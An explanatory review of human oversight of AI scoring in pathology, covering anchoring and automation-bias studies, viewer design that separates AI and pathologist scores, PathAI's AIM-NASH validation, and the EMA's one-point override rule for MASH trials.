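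The average in the experiment was 0.51. In a separate regression, the participant's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI estimate 0.44. Under time pressure the two weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48. Some of this shift toward the AI estimate would probably appear even if pathologists never saw it, because their second estimates and the AI's both depend on the same tissue. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without the AI, so it could not separate this effect from the AI's influence.

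Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5 is sensible if it and the person's own estimate are independent and about equally good, though people usually give other people's advice less weight, around 0.3. It is more worrying that participants still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was further from the truth than their own, although they moved less than they did towards good advice.

The formula is less useful for grades. If a pathologist records fibrosis stage 2 and the software gives stage 3, the pathologist can only keep their stage or switch to the software's, so it is simpler to count how often they switch. *iSight* (2026) did this for protein staining. Pathologists recorded their own labels before seeing the software's. In one set of images, they adopted the AI label in 34% of disagreements about the stain's location, 28% of those about its intensity and 21% of those about its quantity.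 In a second set, the figures were 18% to 21%. Pathologists therefore usually kept their original answer, but these figures do not show how often they were right to do so.

Either measure requires an initial score, so a laboratory that only ever uses concurrent reads cannot calculate it.

### When the software agrees with a mistake

An independent read helps little when the pathologist and the software make the same error. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied this in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, using data from the same experiment. They looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

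They selected cases in which the participant's first and final estimates were both off by more than five percentage points. In 78 of these, the AI estimate was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In those 78 cases, the AI estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer and the participant's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. In 139 cases where the AI estimate was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47 respectively. Participants were also more confident when the AI estimate was close to their mistaken one, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

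The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency, but time pressure slightly weakened it. They suggest that hurried participants relied on the AI whether or not it matched their own view.

The evidence for confirmation bias is weaker than the evidence that AI advice moves estimates. The researchers filtered the two groups of cases differently and chose cases partly because the final answer was wrong. It is also hard to tell which of two close estimates a final answer followed. The practical risk is still clear, because a second reader that flags only disagreements will not flag a mistake it shares with the pathologist. If the pathologist scored the case independently first, the matching scores may look like proof that they are correct. Only a comparison with an outside reference standard can reveal such errors.

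### HER2 scoring, from 2023 to now

Agreement between pathologists and software can be hard to interpret, as a small Swiss study shows. In *Determining HER2 Status by Artificial Intelligence* (Palm, Connolly and colleagues, 2023), three pathologists scored 67 primary breast cancers under a microscope, then scored the same slides again at least two weeks later with a Roche algorithm's results visible. Their agreement with the algorithm rose from 71.6% to 80.6%. As a group, the assisted pathologists also matched the reference standard better than the algorithm alone did (kappa 0.89 versus 0.59).

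The pathologists took some of the algorithm's advice and rejected enough of it to remain more accurate than the algorithm, which suggests successful oversight. But each pathologist's agreement with the reference standard fell after they saw the AI results, from kappas of 0.85–0.88 to 0.61–0.71, so the AI may have led them into errors. However, the reference standard was the consensus of the same three pathologists, which favours their unaided scores. If the algorithm had been right and all three pathologists wrong, a pathologist who changed to the correct score would have counted as less accurate.

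The study also shows the value of human scores that the software has not influenced. In a first set of 475 slides, the algorithm agreed with the pathologists in only 38.3% of cases. It scored 254 slides as 2+, while the pathologists scored 87 as 2+. The laboratory found that its staining procedure differed from the manufacturer's recommendation. After it changed the procedure, agreement in the new set of primary tumours was 77.6%. If the pathologists had seen the AI scores first, they might have given more 2+ scores themselves and hidden some of the problem.

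More recent studies of HER2 scoring mostly report that assistance helps. *Fully Automated Artificial Intelligence Solution* found that agreement between four pathologists scoring 120 slides rose from 75.0% without AI to 83.7% with it. Its reference standard required agreement from at least four out of five breast specialists on a separate panel, which avoids the circularity in the Swiss study.

In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, the pathologists' kappa for HER2 rose from 0.46 to 1.00, but this may mean only that they all copied the software's answer.

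A larger study involved 105 pathologists in ten countries. CancerNetwork's *AI Transforms HER2-Low, HER2-Ultralow Breast Cancer Diagnostics for Pathologists* reports 89.1% accuracy without AI and 96.1% with it. But the pathologists were taking a course, and according to The ASCO Post's *Use of AI Assistance to Improve HER2 Breast Cancer Classifications*, they could use AI only in the last of three exams. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the teaching.

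*Impact of a Machine Learning Powered Algorithm on Pathologist HER2 IHC Scoring* (Shamshoian) is PathAI's study of its own HER2 tool. It reports better agreement between pathologists, particularly on the boundaries between 0 and 1+ and between 1+ and 2+. Pathologists who scored more accurately by hand also made better overrides. An independent read therefore offers most protection when the pathologist scores accurately without the tool, and a laboratory needs some unaided scores to identify those pathologists.

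### What happens when the advice is wrong

The cleanest way to test a reviewer is to plant wrong answers in the software's output and count how many the reviewer accepts. No such pathology experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have been published. The closest is a French study that used an algorithm's own mistakes.

Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to classify 115 biopsy slides from the larynx and nearby throat as normal, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive cancer. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can precede cancer. Each pathologist read every slide with and without AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The random order improves on the Rosbach design because practice could not consistently favour the assisted round.

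Pathologists read slides with invasive cancer 312 times with AI and 312 times without it. They missed the cancer in 35 of the assisted readings and, judging from the reported detection rates, in about 54 of the unassisted ones. The software had also missed the cancer in 19 of the 35, and for five of those 19, pathologists had diagnosed the same slides correctly without AI. Assistance therefore prevented many more missed cancers than it plausibly caused, but it may still have led pathologists to miss some cancers they would otherwise have found.

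The software had marked its answer as low-confidence on all six slides where those 19 misses occurred. Less experienced pathologists tended to follow its answer anyway, despite a written guide and a video tutorial. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence results. But the pathologists corrected the software all three times it misclassified high-grade dysplasia as cancer.

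Radiology experiments with planted errors have had much worse results. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A 30% error rate right after a perfect start is not typical of a working tool, so these figures show how bad the problem can get but don't measure how often it occurs.

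False alarms can have a similar effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

Losses were smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where participants interpreted X-ray examinations before receiving AI feedback. Accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Committing to an answer first may have protected participants, but the readers, images and software all differed from those in the mammography experiment, so the comparison is only suggestive.

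Explanations do not reliably stop AI errors from misleading clinicians. A 2023 randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) cites, found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate even when accompanied by a visual explanation. A heatmap shown during a concurrent read therefore cannot replace the pathologist's independent judgement.

These experiments are also short, and reliance may grow with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists using software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. A laboratory would struggle to distinguish these explanations without independent reads.

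### Whether to require an independent read

The argument for requiring an independent read on every case is that it gives the patient one judgement the software has not influenced. It also gives the laboratory the pathologist's initial score, which it needs to measure anchoring and to notice when a change in staining has made the algorithm less accurate.

AI assistance can improve accuracy, which rose from 83.2% to 91.7% in the study by Guo and colleagues. Pathologists who read a case independently first could still benefit, because they see the AI score before signing out and can correct a mistake. The delay would do harm only if committing to an answer made them too stubborn to accept good advice. That is possible, and the readers in the iSight study did keep most of their original labels. However, a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, found that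 physicians' diagnoses improved whether AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not involve tissue slides, but it is some evidence that the benefit survives a delay.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for combining independent human and AI judgements instead of showing people the AI's advice. In pathology, this could mean that the first pathologist never sees the AI score and a colleague settles any large difference. This would prevent the first pathologist from anchoring on the AI score, but it would take up a second pathologist's time.

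The objection about time is stronger. If the pathologist must first do the whole job unaided, the software saves no time. How much this matters depends on the score. A pathologist can estimate a tumour-cell percentage by eye in seconds, so recording an estimate before seeing the AI score adds little time. Counting hundreds of cells for a careful Ki-67 score takes much longer, and the laboratory may have bought the software to avoid that work.

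Requiring an independent read before showing the AI score would also create extra work where pathologists are inconsistent. On lobular inflammation, specialists barely agree with their own earlier scores, so independent reads would produce many disagreements that mean very little, and someone would have to resolve each one. A pathologist may also enter a quick guess just to reveal the AI score, and the laboratory would then record that guess as an independent read.

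On the present evidence, permanently requiring an independent read for every score is hard to justify. It makes more sense to require independent reads for all cases when a laboratory introduces a tool or changes its stain or scanner, and then for a random sample. If one case in ten has an independent read, the 18.3% time saving in the lung trial falls only to about 16.5%, before counting the time to compare scores. The laboratory can use the sample to measure how far its pathologists are drifting towards the software, but sampling does not prevent anchoring in the other cases.

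A laboratory could add independent reads for cases where a small error would change treatment, such as HER2 scores near the border between 0 and 1+. But if the viewer prompts for an independent read only when the hidden AI score is near a border, the pathologist can infer roughly what the software found. Mixing in randomly chosen cases makes that inference much weaker.

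## Keeping AI output distinct from human assessment in the viewer

The viewer has to support whichever reading order a laboratory chooses, and a colleague who opens the case later needs to see immediately which numbers came from software. Six design choices help with this.

| Design choice | Error it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fields for the AI score and the pathologist's score | A correction wipes out the AI score, or someone mistakes one score for the other | Expert judgement only |
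| Pathologist's field starts empty | An AI score becomes a "human" score without anyone deciding on it | Expert judgement, with indirect support from anchoring experiments |
| Label with product and version | Someone pools scores from different versions | Expert judgement, and regulators' need to know the version |
| Visible "not yet reviewed" status | Someone acts on a score that no pathologist has checked | Expert judgement only |
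| Overlays that switch off | Colour covers the tissue the pathologist needs to examine | Pathologists' own reports |
| AI score hidden until the pathologist saves an independent read | The AI score pulls the pathologist's first estimate | Anchoring experiments, though none compared viewers |

No published usability study appears to have compared pathology viewers with and without these features, but product manuals show what developers have built. One public example is PathAI's *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023), the user manual for its liver-scoring tool. PathAI labels the tool for research use only, so the manual shows one design for drug trials, not what a regulator would require of a product for patient care.

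### Fields, labels and status

The AIM-NASH viewer lists the software's scores in a Results panel. In the manual, the entries have names such as "Steatosis Score", and only the description next to each name identifies the grade as "AI-derived". A pathologist's grade could have the same name, so calling the two fields "AI steatosis grade" and "Pathologist's steatosis grade" would make the source of each grade clear.

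In PathAI's *EMA Novel Methodology Qualification Briefing Document* (2023), pathologists can "modify" an AI score they disagree with. If a viewer overwrote the AI score, a 1 that a pathologist changed to 3 would look the same as a 3 the pathologist accepted. AISight, the platform that runs AIM-NASH, automatically determines whether a disagreement is large enough to need a second pathologist. This requires comparing the two scores, so AISight should also be able to show them side by side.

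PathAI's main study of pathologists using the tool separated AI scores from pathologists' scores more than the finished product does. The pathologists saw the AI scores in AISight but typed their own into a separate data-entry system, because AISight could not yet record them. The European Medicines Agency accepted the company's assurance that AISight now has the same data-entry functions. The change may be harmless, but copying a number is easier within one program than between two, and the study cannot show whether this affects how often pathologists agree with the software.

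The pathologist's score field should start empty. If it is pre-filled with the AI score, a pathologist clicking through a long list of cases can accept that score without ever making a decision. An empty field does less to prevent anchoring, because the AI score will still influence a pathologist who can see it. Entering scores manually also allows typing errors, but the viewer can catch some of them by rejecting impossible values, such as a ballooning grade of 3.

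AIM-NASH users find the software version under the Help menu. A menu like this normally shows the current version, which may not be the one that scored a biopsy last year. The European Medicines Agency lists versions 1.0.0, 1.1.0, 1.2.1, 1.3.1 and 1.4, and the manual covers 1.5. PathAI classed the changes up to 1.4 as low-risk. But the agency's qualification applies only to the tool in its locked state, and a company seeking approval for a drug must document even minor later changes. The company can do this reliably only if the version number is recorded with each score.

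Warnings should stay with the score too. According to PathAI, AIM-NASH does not run on images in the wrong file format or from the wrong scanner manufacturer. If only the scanner model is wrong, it displays a warning but still scores the slide. It also accepts images at about 0.5 micrometres per pixel, which is typical of a 20x scan, even though PathAI validated it only on 40x scans. If the viewer doesn't repeat these limits beside the score, the score will look like any other to the pathologist.

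A "not yet reviewed" status matters because scores exist before any pathologist opens the case. AISight starts the algorithm as soon as the slides finish uploading, and its users include sponsors, trial managers and data managers as well as pathologists. PathAI requires a pathologist to review the results before final reporting, but anyone viewing the scores needs to know whether that has happened. Each score should have its own status, since the pathologist accepts or rejects the four liver features one by one. The status should change only when the pathologist records a decision, because a pathologist can open a slide without reviewing it.

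### Hiding the score until the pathologist has finished

Paige Prostate relies on the pathologist to keep its output switched off during the first read. A viewer can enforce this by hiding the AI score until the pathologist saves an independent read.

Overlays can reveal an AI score even when the viewer hides the number. The steatosis grade depends on how much of the liver contains fat: under 5% is grade 0, 5–33% is grade 1, 33–66% is grade 2 and anything above that is grade 3. A pathologist who sees yellow fat markings over half the tissue can guess that the AI score is grade 2. The viewer should also hide the overlays for scored features and any AI score in the list of waiting cases. Markings for folds and blur can stay visible, since they show which tissue is unusable without revealing a grade.

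The viewer also needs to lock the pathologist's saved read before it reveals the AI score. Otherwise the pathologist could look at the AI score and then change the "independent" one. If the pathologist notices a mistake afterwards, the correction should appear as a new entry.

### Repeated and outdated runs

Before the main validation studies, PathAI checked whether AIM-NASH gave the same scores inside AISight as it had on the company's development system. For one sample, the viewer displayed two sets of results and overlays on both the H&E and trichrome slides, which engineers traced to the algorithm having run twice. PathAI did not count this as a failed test, but it fixed the fault and confirmed the fix in a second round of testing. It described the problems found in this testing as disruptions to workflow that did not greatly affect safety.

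That judgement was fair in this case because AIM-NASH gives the same score whenever it analyses the same image. The danger is greater when two runs differ, which can happen in routine use. Users can replace a poor slide and rerun the algorithm, and pathologists can outline tissue to exclude, which makes the software recalculate the score.

Rescanning the same slide can change the fibrosis stage the AI assigns. When PathAI scanned the same glass slides on three different days with the same scanner, the stages matched in 92.6% of comparisons, according to the European Medicines Agency. When three sites scanned the same slides, agreement fell to 86.8%.

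A viewer should show one current result, labelled with the image, software version and time of the run, and display only the overlay from that run. Older results belong in a history that the pathologist can open. If a new run arrives after the pathologist has reviewed the case, the status should return to "not yet reviewed", and the pathologist's earlier decision should stay attached to the result they saw. If the same version gives different scores for the same image and selected tissue, the viewer should withhold both scores and report a fault.

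These rules also rest on judgement, as nobody appears to have tested them. They would at least stop a pathologist from treating a duplicate score as a second opinion, since two identical scores from one algorithm are no stronger as evidence than one.

### How PathAI tested the overlays

AIM-NASH marks fat in yellow, ballooned cells in light blue, inflammation in green, scarring in orange and artefacts in grey. The pathologist can switch the overlays off or adjust their transparency. In early user studies, pathologists reported using the colours to find a feature, then zooming in and switching the overlay on and off to examine the cells. These reports are the main evidence for making overlays switchable, but they do not show that the switch improves accuracy.

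PathAI also tested whether the colours were in the right places. It took frames of 500 by 500 micrometres from 222 whole-slide images. A pathologist who had not helped develop the software, and who could not see the overlays, selected 160 frames for each feature. Three other liver pathologists then judged whether the overlay in each frame missed too much of the feature or marked too much.

For fat and scarring, the overlay could miss up to 10% of the frame's area. For ballooning and inflammation, it had to pick out enough of the feature to give the frame the correct grade. It only had to identify artefacts. An overlay counted as marking too much if it wrongly covered more than 20% of the frame. PathAI averaged the three pathologists' results and required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 85%, to keep a feature from passing by chance.

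| Overlay | Found enough of the feature (lower bound) | Did not mark too much (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 96% (93.2%) | 100% (97.7%) |
| Lobular inflammation | 94% (91.5%) | 99.2% (98.3%) |
| Ballooning | 87% (83.3%) | 92.1% (89.9%) |
| Fibrosis | 97% (94.6%) | 99.8% (99.3%) |
| Artefacts, H&E | 97% (95.0%) | 97.3% (94.8%) |
| Artefacts, trichrome | 99% (96.8%) | 93.1% (90.0%) |

Only ballooning missed the criterion. But the test was easier than it appears from the table, because PathAI used the software's output to guide the initial search for frames. This probably made the sample less likely to include areas where the software had wrongly found nothing. The company tried to limit this bias by sampling about twice as many frames as it needed and leaving the final selection to the pathologist.

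The 20% allowance was also generous for ballooning and inflammation, which often cover less than 20% of a frame. If ballooned cells filled 5% of a frame and the overlay covered those cells plus another 15% of the frame, it would have marked four times the correct area and still passed.

### Why the regulator accepted the ballooning result

Most of the shortfall came from one pathologist, identified as C.

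| Ballooning | Pathologist A | Pathologist B | Pathologist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in which they saw ballooning | 92 | 71 | 111 |
| Overlay found enough | 96% | 94% | 72% |
| Overlay did not mark too much | 100% | 100% | 76% |

PathAI concluded that C probably counted as ballooned a type of cell that the other two did not. The results partly support this. All three pathologists saw ballooning in 65 frames, and C thought the overlay had missed too much in 10 of them. C's 72% success rate means there were about 31 such frames in total, so about 21 were among the 46 frames in which at least one colleague saw no ballooning.

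However, C also thought the overlay marked too much in nearly a quarter of the frames. Someone who simply counted more cells as ballooned than the software did should have had fewer complaints of that kind. C seems to have disagreed with the software about which cells were ballooned as well as how many. The study had no agreed answer to show who was right, and one would be hard to get. PathAI cites a 2022 study by Brunt and colleagues in which nine liver pathologists annotated the same slide and all agreed on only one ballooned cell.

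The European Medicines Agency acknowledged that the overlay study had formally failed. It accepted the tool anyway because ballooning is known to be the hardest feature to score, PathAI had an explanation for the odd result, and the other success rates were high. It also expected errors in the overlay to have little effect, since a pathologist reads the slide as well. In separate studies, the tool's ballooning grades had matched an expert panel's grades better than individual pathologists' grades did.

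Those separate studies are the best reason for accepting the tool, because a trial uses the grade, not the overlay. The argument about the pathologist's own reading is weaker, because overlays are meant to direct the pathologist's attention, and a pathologist who follows them is not an independent check on them. A laboratory running a similar test could decide in advance to leave any failed overlay off by default.

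### Whether overlays help pathologists verify a score

In the main study, pathologists rated the overlays from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). They gave a neutral 3 40–50% of the time and a 1 only 2–5% of the time. They rated the overlays useful or very useful about 35% of the time for steatosis and fibrosis, 38% for inflammation and 44% for ballooning.

The overlay pathologists liked most was therefore the one that had performed worst. This makes some sense, because people welcome help with a difficult task, but pathologists are also least likely to notice a wrong marking when they are unsure what a correct one looks like. The ratings measure how helpful the overlays felt, not whether pathologists caught more errors.

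Pathologists can use AIM-NASH's overlays to check its scores because the software calculates the scores from the same markings. If a fold in the tissue is orange, the software has treated it as scarring and the fibrosis stage may be wrong. If grey covers good tissue, the software has left that tissue out. Either error gives the pathologist a specific reason to doubt the score.

The overlay does not show how the software derived a score from its markings. Fibrosis stages depend on where the scars lie and whether they form bridges across the tissue, but the overlay colours all disease-related scarring orange. The software could mark every scar correctly and still assign the wrong stage, so the pathologist has to judge the pattern from the tissue.

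Overlays may also make a wrong score more convincing. A pathologist who is unsure about a swollen cell may count it as ballooned because the overlay colors it light blue. In one comparison of 79 slides, pairs of pathologists using AIM-NASH agreed almost perfectly on ballooning, with weighted kappas of 0.97 to 1, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 for pathologists reading without it. The assisted pathologists probably let most of the AI grades stand, since experts who disagree this much on their own are unlikely to have all reached the same view independently. The study's rules encouraged this, because pathologists could reject a grade only if they disagreed by at least two points. All the assisted pathologists had both the score and the overlays, so the comparison cannot show how much the overlays contributed.

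Visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased advice in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, so overlays may not protect pathologists either. A laboratory could test this by giving pathologists a mixture of correct and incorrect AI scores, some with overlays and some without. If overlays help pathologists verify scores, they should accept fewer incorrect scores with overlays than without, and about as many correct ones. If overlays only make scores more persuasive, pathologists will accept more of both.

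Without such a test, it is safer for slides to open with the overlays off, so that the pathologist can look at the tissue first and then switch them on to see what the software counted. The pathologist should also examine the uncoloured areas, because checking only the coloured ones can reveal false markings but not anything the software missed.

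## Accepting, rejecting or replacing a score before it is reported

After comparing the AI score with the tissue, the pathologist decides whether to enter it unchanged in the report or trial database, replace it with a human score, or let the case go forward with no score. Several checks come before that decision, and their order matters because there is no point in debating a fibrosis stage that the software calculated from a blurred slide.

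### The review in order

The pathologist first decides whether the slide is good enough to score, because the software may score it regardless. According to PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023), AIM-NASH always returns a score if tissue is present, and the pathologist must judge the tissue, stain and scan. The European Medicines Agency mentions a few exceptions, seven slides in the company's main study that were too blurry for the tool to score. Pathologists turn down many more. In an earlier test on 250 cases, they judged 19 H&E slides and 29 trichrome slides impossible to evaluate.

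The pathologist can ask for a new scan or a new stain, and should say which. A rescan fixes blur but not a faded stain. AIM-NASH's fibrosis stages were less consistent on slides from the REGENERATE trial, reportedly because many of its trichrome slides were faded and several years old.

The second check is whether the software analysed the right tissue. *PD-L1 expression assessment in Angiosarcoma improves with artificial intelligence support* (Reith, Jarosch and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows how this can go wrong. The tool estimates the percentage of tumour cells that are PD-L1-positive in angiosarcoma, a rare cancer of the blood and lymph vessels. It divides the slide into patches, rates each from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be tumour, and normally counts cells only in patches rated above 0.6. If fewer than ten patches qualify, it lowers the threshold until at least ten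 do. A slide with very little tumour therefore still gets a percentage, based partly on patches rated 0.6 or lower.

Next, the pathologist looks for anything the software was not built to report. Reith and colleagues could not confirm the original diagnosis of angiosarcoma in 16 sarcomas. Software can calculate a PD-L1 percentage for such a tumour, but even a correct percentage is dangerous beside the wrong diagnosis. Liver trials have the same problem. A liver inflamed by viral hepatitis can still receive an inflammation grade, so a biopsy can have qualifying scores without showing MASH.

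The pathologist judges the scores only after that, one at a time. A bad trichrome stain affects only AIM-NASH's fibrosis stage, so it is not a reason to reject the other three scores.

| What the pathologist finds | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred, faded or insufficient tissue | Request a new scan, stain or section, or reject the score if that fails | The new AI score once reviewed, or "not evaluable" |
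| The software counted the wrong tissue | Exclude it and recompute | The new AI score, once reviewed |
| Signs of another disease | Reject any score that no longer applies | The finding, with any scores that still apply |
| Right tissue, wrong score | Reject the score and replace it if possible | The pathologist's score |
| A score that fits the tissue | Accept | The AI score |

A pathologist who rejects a score should record a specific reason, such as "tissue fold counted as scar", rather than just "disagree". The laboratory then knows what to fix, and colleagues can see why the number changed. Writing a reason may also make pathologists consider whether the software is wrong or they just tend to score higher. They should do all this before sign-out, because a doctor may act on the report as soon as it is released. The EU AI Act will require that users can reject a score, but it leaves the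 procedure to the people running the laboratory.

### Changing the input or changing the number

Excluding tissue and recomputing is different from typing in a new score, even when the results are close. The PD-L1 tumour score is a simple fraction:

tumour proportion score = PD-L1-positive tumour cells ÷ all tumour cells

Suppose the software counts 1,000 tumour cells, 300 of them positive, and reports a score of 30%. The pathologist notices that 250 of the positive cells, crowded into one corner of the slide, are macrophages, which are immune cells and should not count towards this score. Excluding that corner removes 250 cells from both the positive count and the total, so the score becomes 50 ÷ 750, or 6.7%.

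The pathologist could instead have looked at the slide and entered 5%, but that would be a human estimate, affected by any tendency the pathologist has to score high or low. The 6.7% is still an AI score. Anyone who excludes the same corner with the same software should get the same result, and the score can be compared with those of other patients.

Excluding tissue only fixes errors confined to particular areas of the slide. If the software mistakes faint staining for no staining across the whole slide, the pathologist has to reject the score.

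Excluding areas and rerunning the software also makes it easy to steer the result. A pathologist who thinks 30% is too high could keep removing dark areas until the number looks right, and the result would still be labelled an AI score. To prevent this, the pathologist should choose areas based on what the tissue is and exclude every area of that kind, including those whose removal would move the score the other way. Marking all the exclusions before rerunning the software also helps, because the new score then cannot influence the choice.

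### The European Medicines Agency's conditions for AIM-NASH

When the agency qualifies a tool, it agrees a "context of use", which sets out what the tool is for and how people must use it. For AIM-NASH, this covers deciding who can enter phase 2 and 3 trials of MASH drugs and measuring whether the drug worked. The slides must be scanned on an Aperio AT2. The pathologist confirms that the sample can be evaluated, looks for additional findings, and then accepts or rejects each of the four scores.

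The context of use describes the tool as an aid to "a single central pathologist", whereas PathAI proposed only "the pathologist" in 2023. This matters because trials often use two central readers, with a third to settle disagreements. The European Medicines Agency expects AIM-NASH and one pathologist to replace that panel, so in most cases only one person checks the score.

The agency also accepted a rule for handling disagreements:

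- If the pathologist's own score is within one point of the AI score, this counts as acceptance. The pathologist records agreement and signs out the case.
- If the two differ by two points or more, the pathologist rejects the AI score and the case goes to a second pathologist for a consensus review.
- If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

These thresholds come from the workflow that PathAI proposed and the agency found acceptable. The context of use mentions only accepting and rejecting a score. The agency leaves the procedure after a rejection to each trial's protocol, so the second and third steps may vary between trials.

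The rule has different effects on different scales, because some scales barely have room for a two-point difference.

| AI score | Ballooning (0–2): rejected if the pathologist's score is | Steatosis or inflammation (0–3): rejected if | Fibrosis (0–4): rejected if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 1 | Never | 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
| 3 | – | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | – | – | 0, 1 or 2 |

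A pathologist can never reject a ballooning grade of 1 for being the wrong grade, because the other grades, 0 and 2, are each one point away and a one-point difference is not enough for rejection. This would come up often, since AIM-NASH gave a ballooning grade of 1 to 58 of 145 slides (40%) in one round of a test. The pathologist could still reject the score because of a poor sample or signs of another disease.

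Small differences can also add up. If AIM-NASH gives 1 each for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning, the total is 3, which is too low for most trials. Under the rule, a pathologist who would have given 2 for each, for a total of 6, has still accepted all three scores.

### When one fibrosis stage decides trial entry

Suppose a trial admits patients with fibrosis stage 2 or 3, as one of the semaglutide trials in PathAI's studies did. A patient's biopsy scores 2 for steatosis, 1 for inflammation and 1 for ballooning, and the pathologist agrees with all three grades. The total is 4, with at least one point for each feature, so the patient meets the activity requirement.

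AIM-NASH scores the fibrosis as stage 1. The pathologist sees scarring both among the liver cells and around the portal tracts, the channels that carry blood vessels and bile ducts. Scarring in both places makes it stage 2. But a one-point difference counts as accepting the AI's score, so stage 1 stands and the patient cannot enter the trial.

Suppose the pathologist had seen stage 3. That is a two-point difference, so a second pathologist reviews the case. The patient can enter if the two settle on stage 2 or 3, or if they cannot agree, because the first pathologist's stage 3 then stands.

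| AI stage | Pathologist's stage | What happens | Can the patient enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Counts as acceptance | No |
| 2 | 1 | Counts as acceptance | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | Counts as acceptance | Yes, although the pathologist sees cirrhosis |
| 1 | 3 | Second pathologist reviews | Yes, unless the two agree on a stage outside 2–3 |

This gives pathologists an incentive to record a score they believe is wrong. A pathologist who is sure that the patient has stage 2 fibrosis can't get the case reviewed by recording a 2, but can by recording a 3.

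PathAI's main study suggests that errors in the other direction may be more common. The European Medicines Agency concluded that AIM-NASH puts more patients in stages 2 and 3 than individual pathologists do. Judged against an expert panel, it correctly identified 9.3 percentage points more of the patients who belonged in those stages than the pathologists did, but correctly excluded 8.6 points fewer of those who did not. The agency considered it debatable whether this was chance or a property of the tool. If it is a property of the tool, the one-point rule will admit patients the pathologist would have excluded more often than it will exclude patients the pathologist would have admitted.

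A one-point difference also matters at the end of a trial. In the phase 3 trial of the MASH drug resmetirom, one of the two main goals was an improvement in fibrosis of at least one stage. The rule therefore tolerates a difference as large as the smallest improvement that would meet this goal. If AIM-NASH stages a patient's fibrosis at 3 before treatment and 2 afterwards, the patient counts as improved, even if the pathologist saw stage 3 both times.

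### The case for a one-point tolerance

The tolerance is meant to reduce individual bias and inconsistency, which unlimited overrides would bring back. In one of PathAI's studies, pairs of pathologists gave exactly the same inflammation grade 45% of the time. If pathologists differ from the software about as often as they differ from each other, and replace every score they disagree with, more than half of the inflammation grades would again be one person's opinion.

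A trial depends more on the change between two biopsies than on either score alone. If the software always stages a certain pattern of scarring one stage too low, the error cancels out when the trial measures improvement by comparing a patient's first and last biopsies. If a pathologist corrects only one of the two scores, the scores can show a change that never happened. The error cancels out only if the software makes it both times, and it can still affect trial entry, which depends on a single biopsy.

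In the main study, pathologists using AIM-NASH matched the expert panel better than unaided pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, but there was almost no difference on steatosis and fibrosis. The argument for limiting overrides is therefore weakest for fibrosis, where one stage can also decide whether a patient gets into a trial.

### The objection that it narrows the override

Under this rule, a pathologist who believes a score is wrong can reject it only if it is off by at least two points. One-point disagreements came up in 15–22% of cases in the main study, depending on the feature, so tolerating them affects many more scores than allowing rejection at two points does. It also means a pathologist can be responsible for a fibrosis stage that they would not have given and could not change.

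The last step has the opposite weakness, because when the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's score stands, however unusual it is. The pathologist and the software are furthest apart in these cases, and the result depends on one person's habits, which the tolerance was meant to control. PathAI's own expert panels broke ties with a third pathologist who did not know what the first two had disagreed about. Trials could do the same with little extra work, because two-point disagreements are rare.

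A better rule could keep the one-point tolerance for inflammation and ballooning, where it has the most support, but require a second pathologist to read any case where the fibrosis difference changes whether the patient can enter the trial. This would mean more second reads, but not for every one-point difference, since stages 2 and 3 both qualify in the example above. A company planning this should discuss it with the agency first, because it departs from the workflow the agency reviewed.

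### Sensitivity analyses on rejected slides

The European Medicines Agency was concerned instead that a trial following the rule mixes two methods, since most slides keep their AI scores but two people score the rejected slides. PathAI said it monitors rejections and had recorded only negligible numbers. The agency still advises drug companies to plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under different assumptions to see whether the result changes.

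Here, the company would calculate the drug's effect twice, once with human scores for the rejected slides and once with AI scores for every slide. In an invented trial with 200 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo, the first calculation might show that 60 patients improved on the drug and 40 on placebo, a difference of 10 percentage points. If the second showed 57 and 41, the drug's advantage would fall to 8 points, meaning that a fifth of its apparent effect came from the overrides.

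It is worth comparing rejections between the treatment groups even if they are rare. A drug might change how liver tissue looks and cause the software to score it wrongly, and then most of the rejections could come from the treated group. A few rejections spread evenly across both groups would be much less of a problem.

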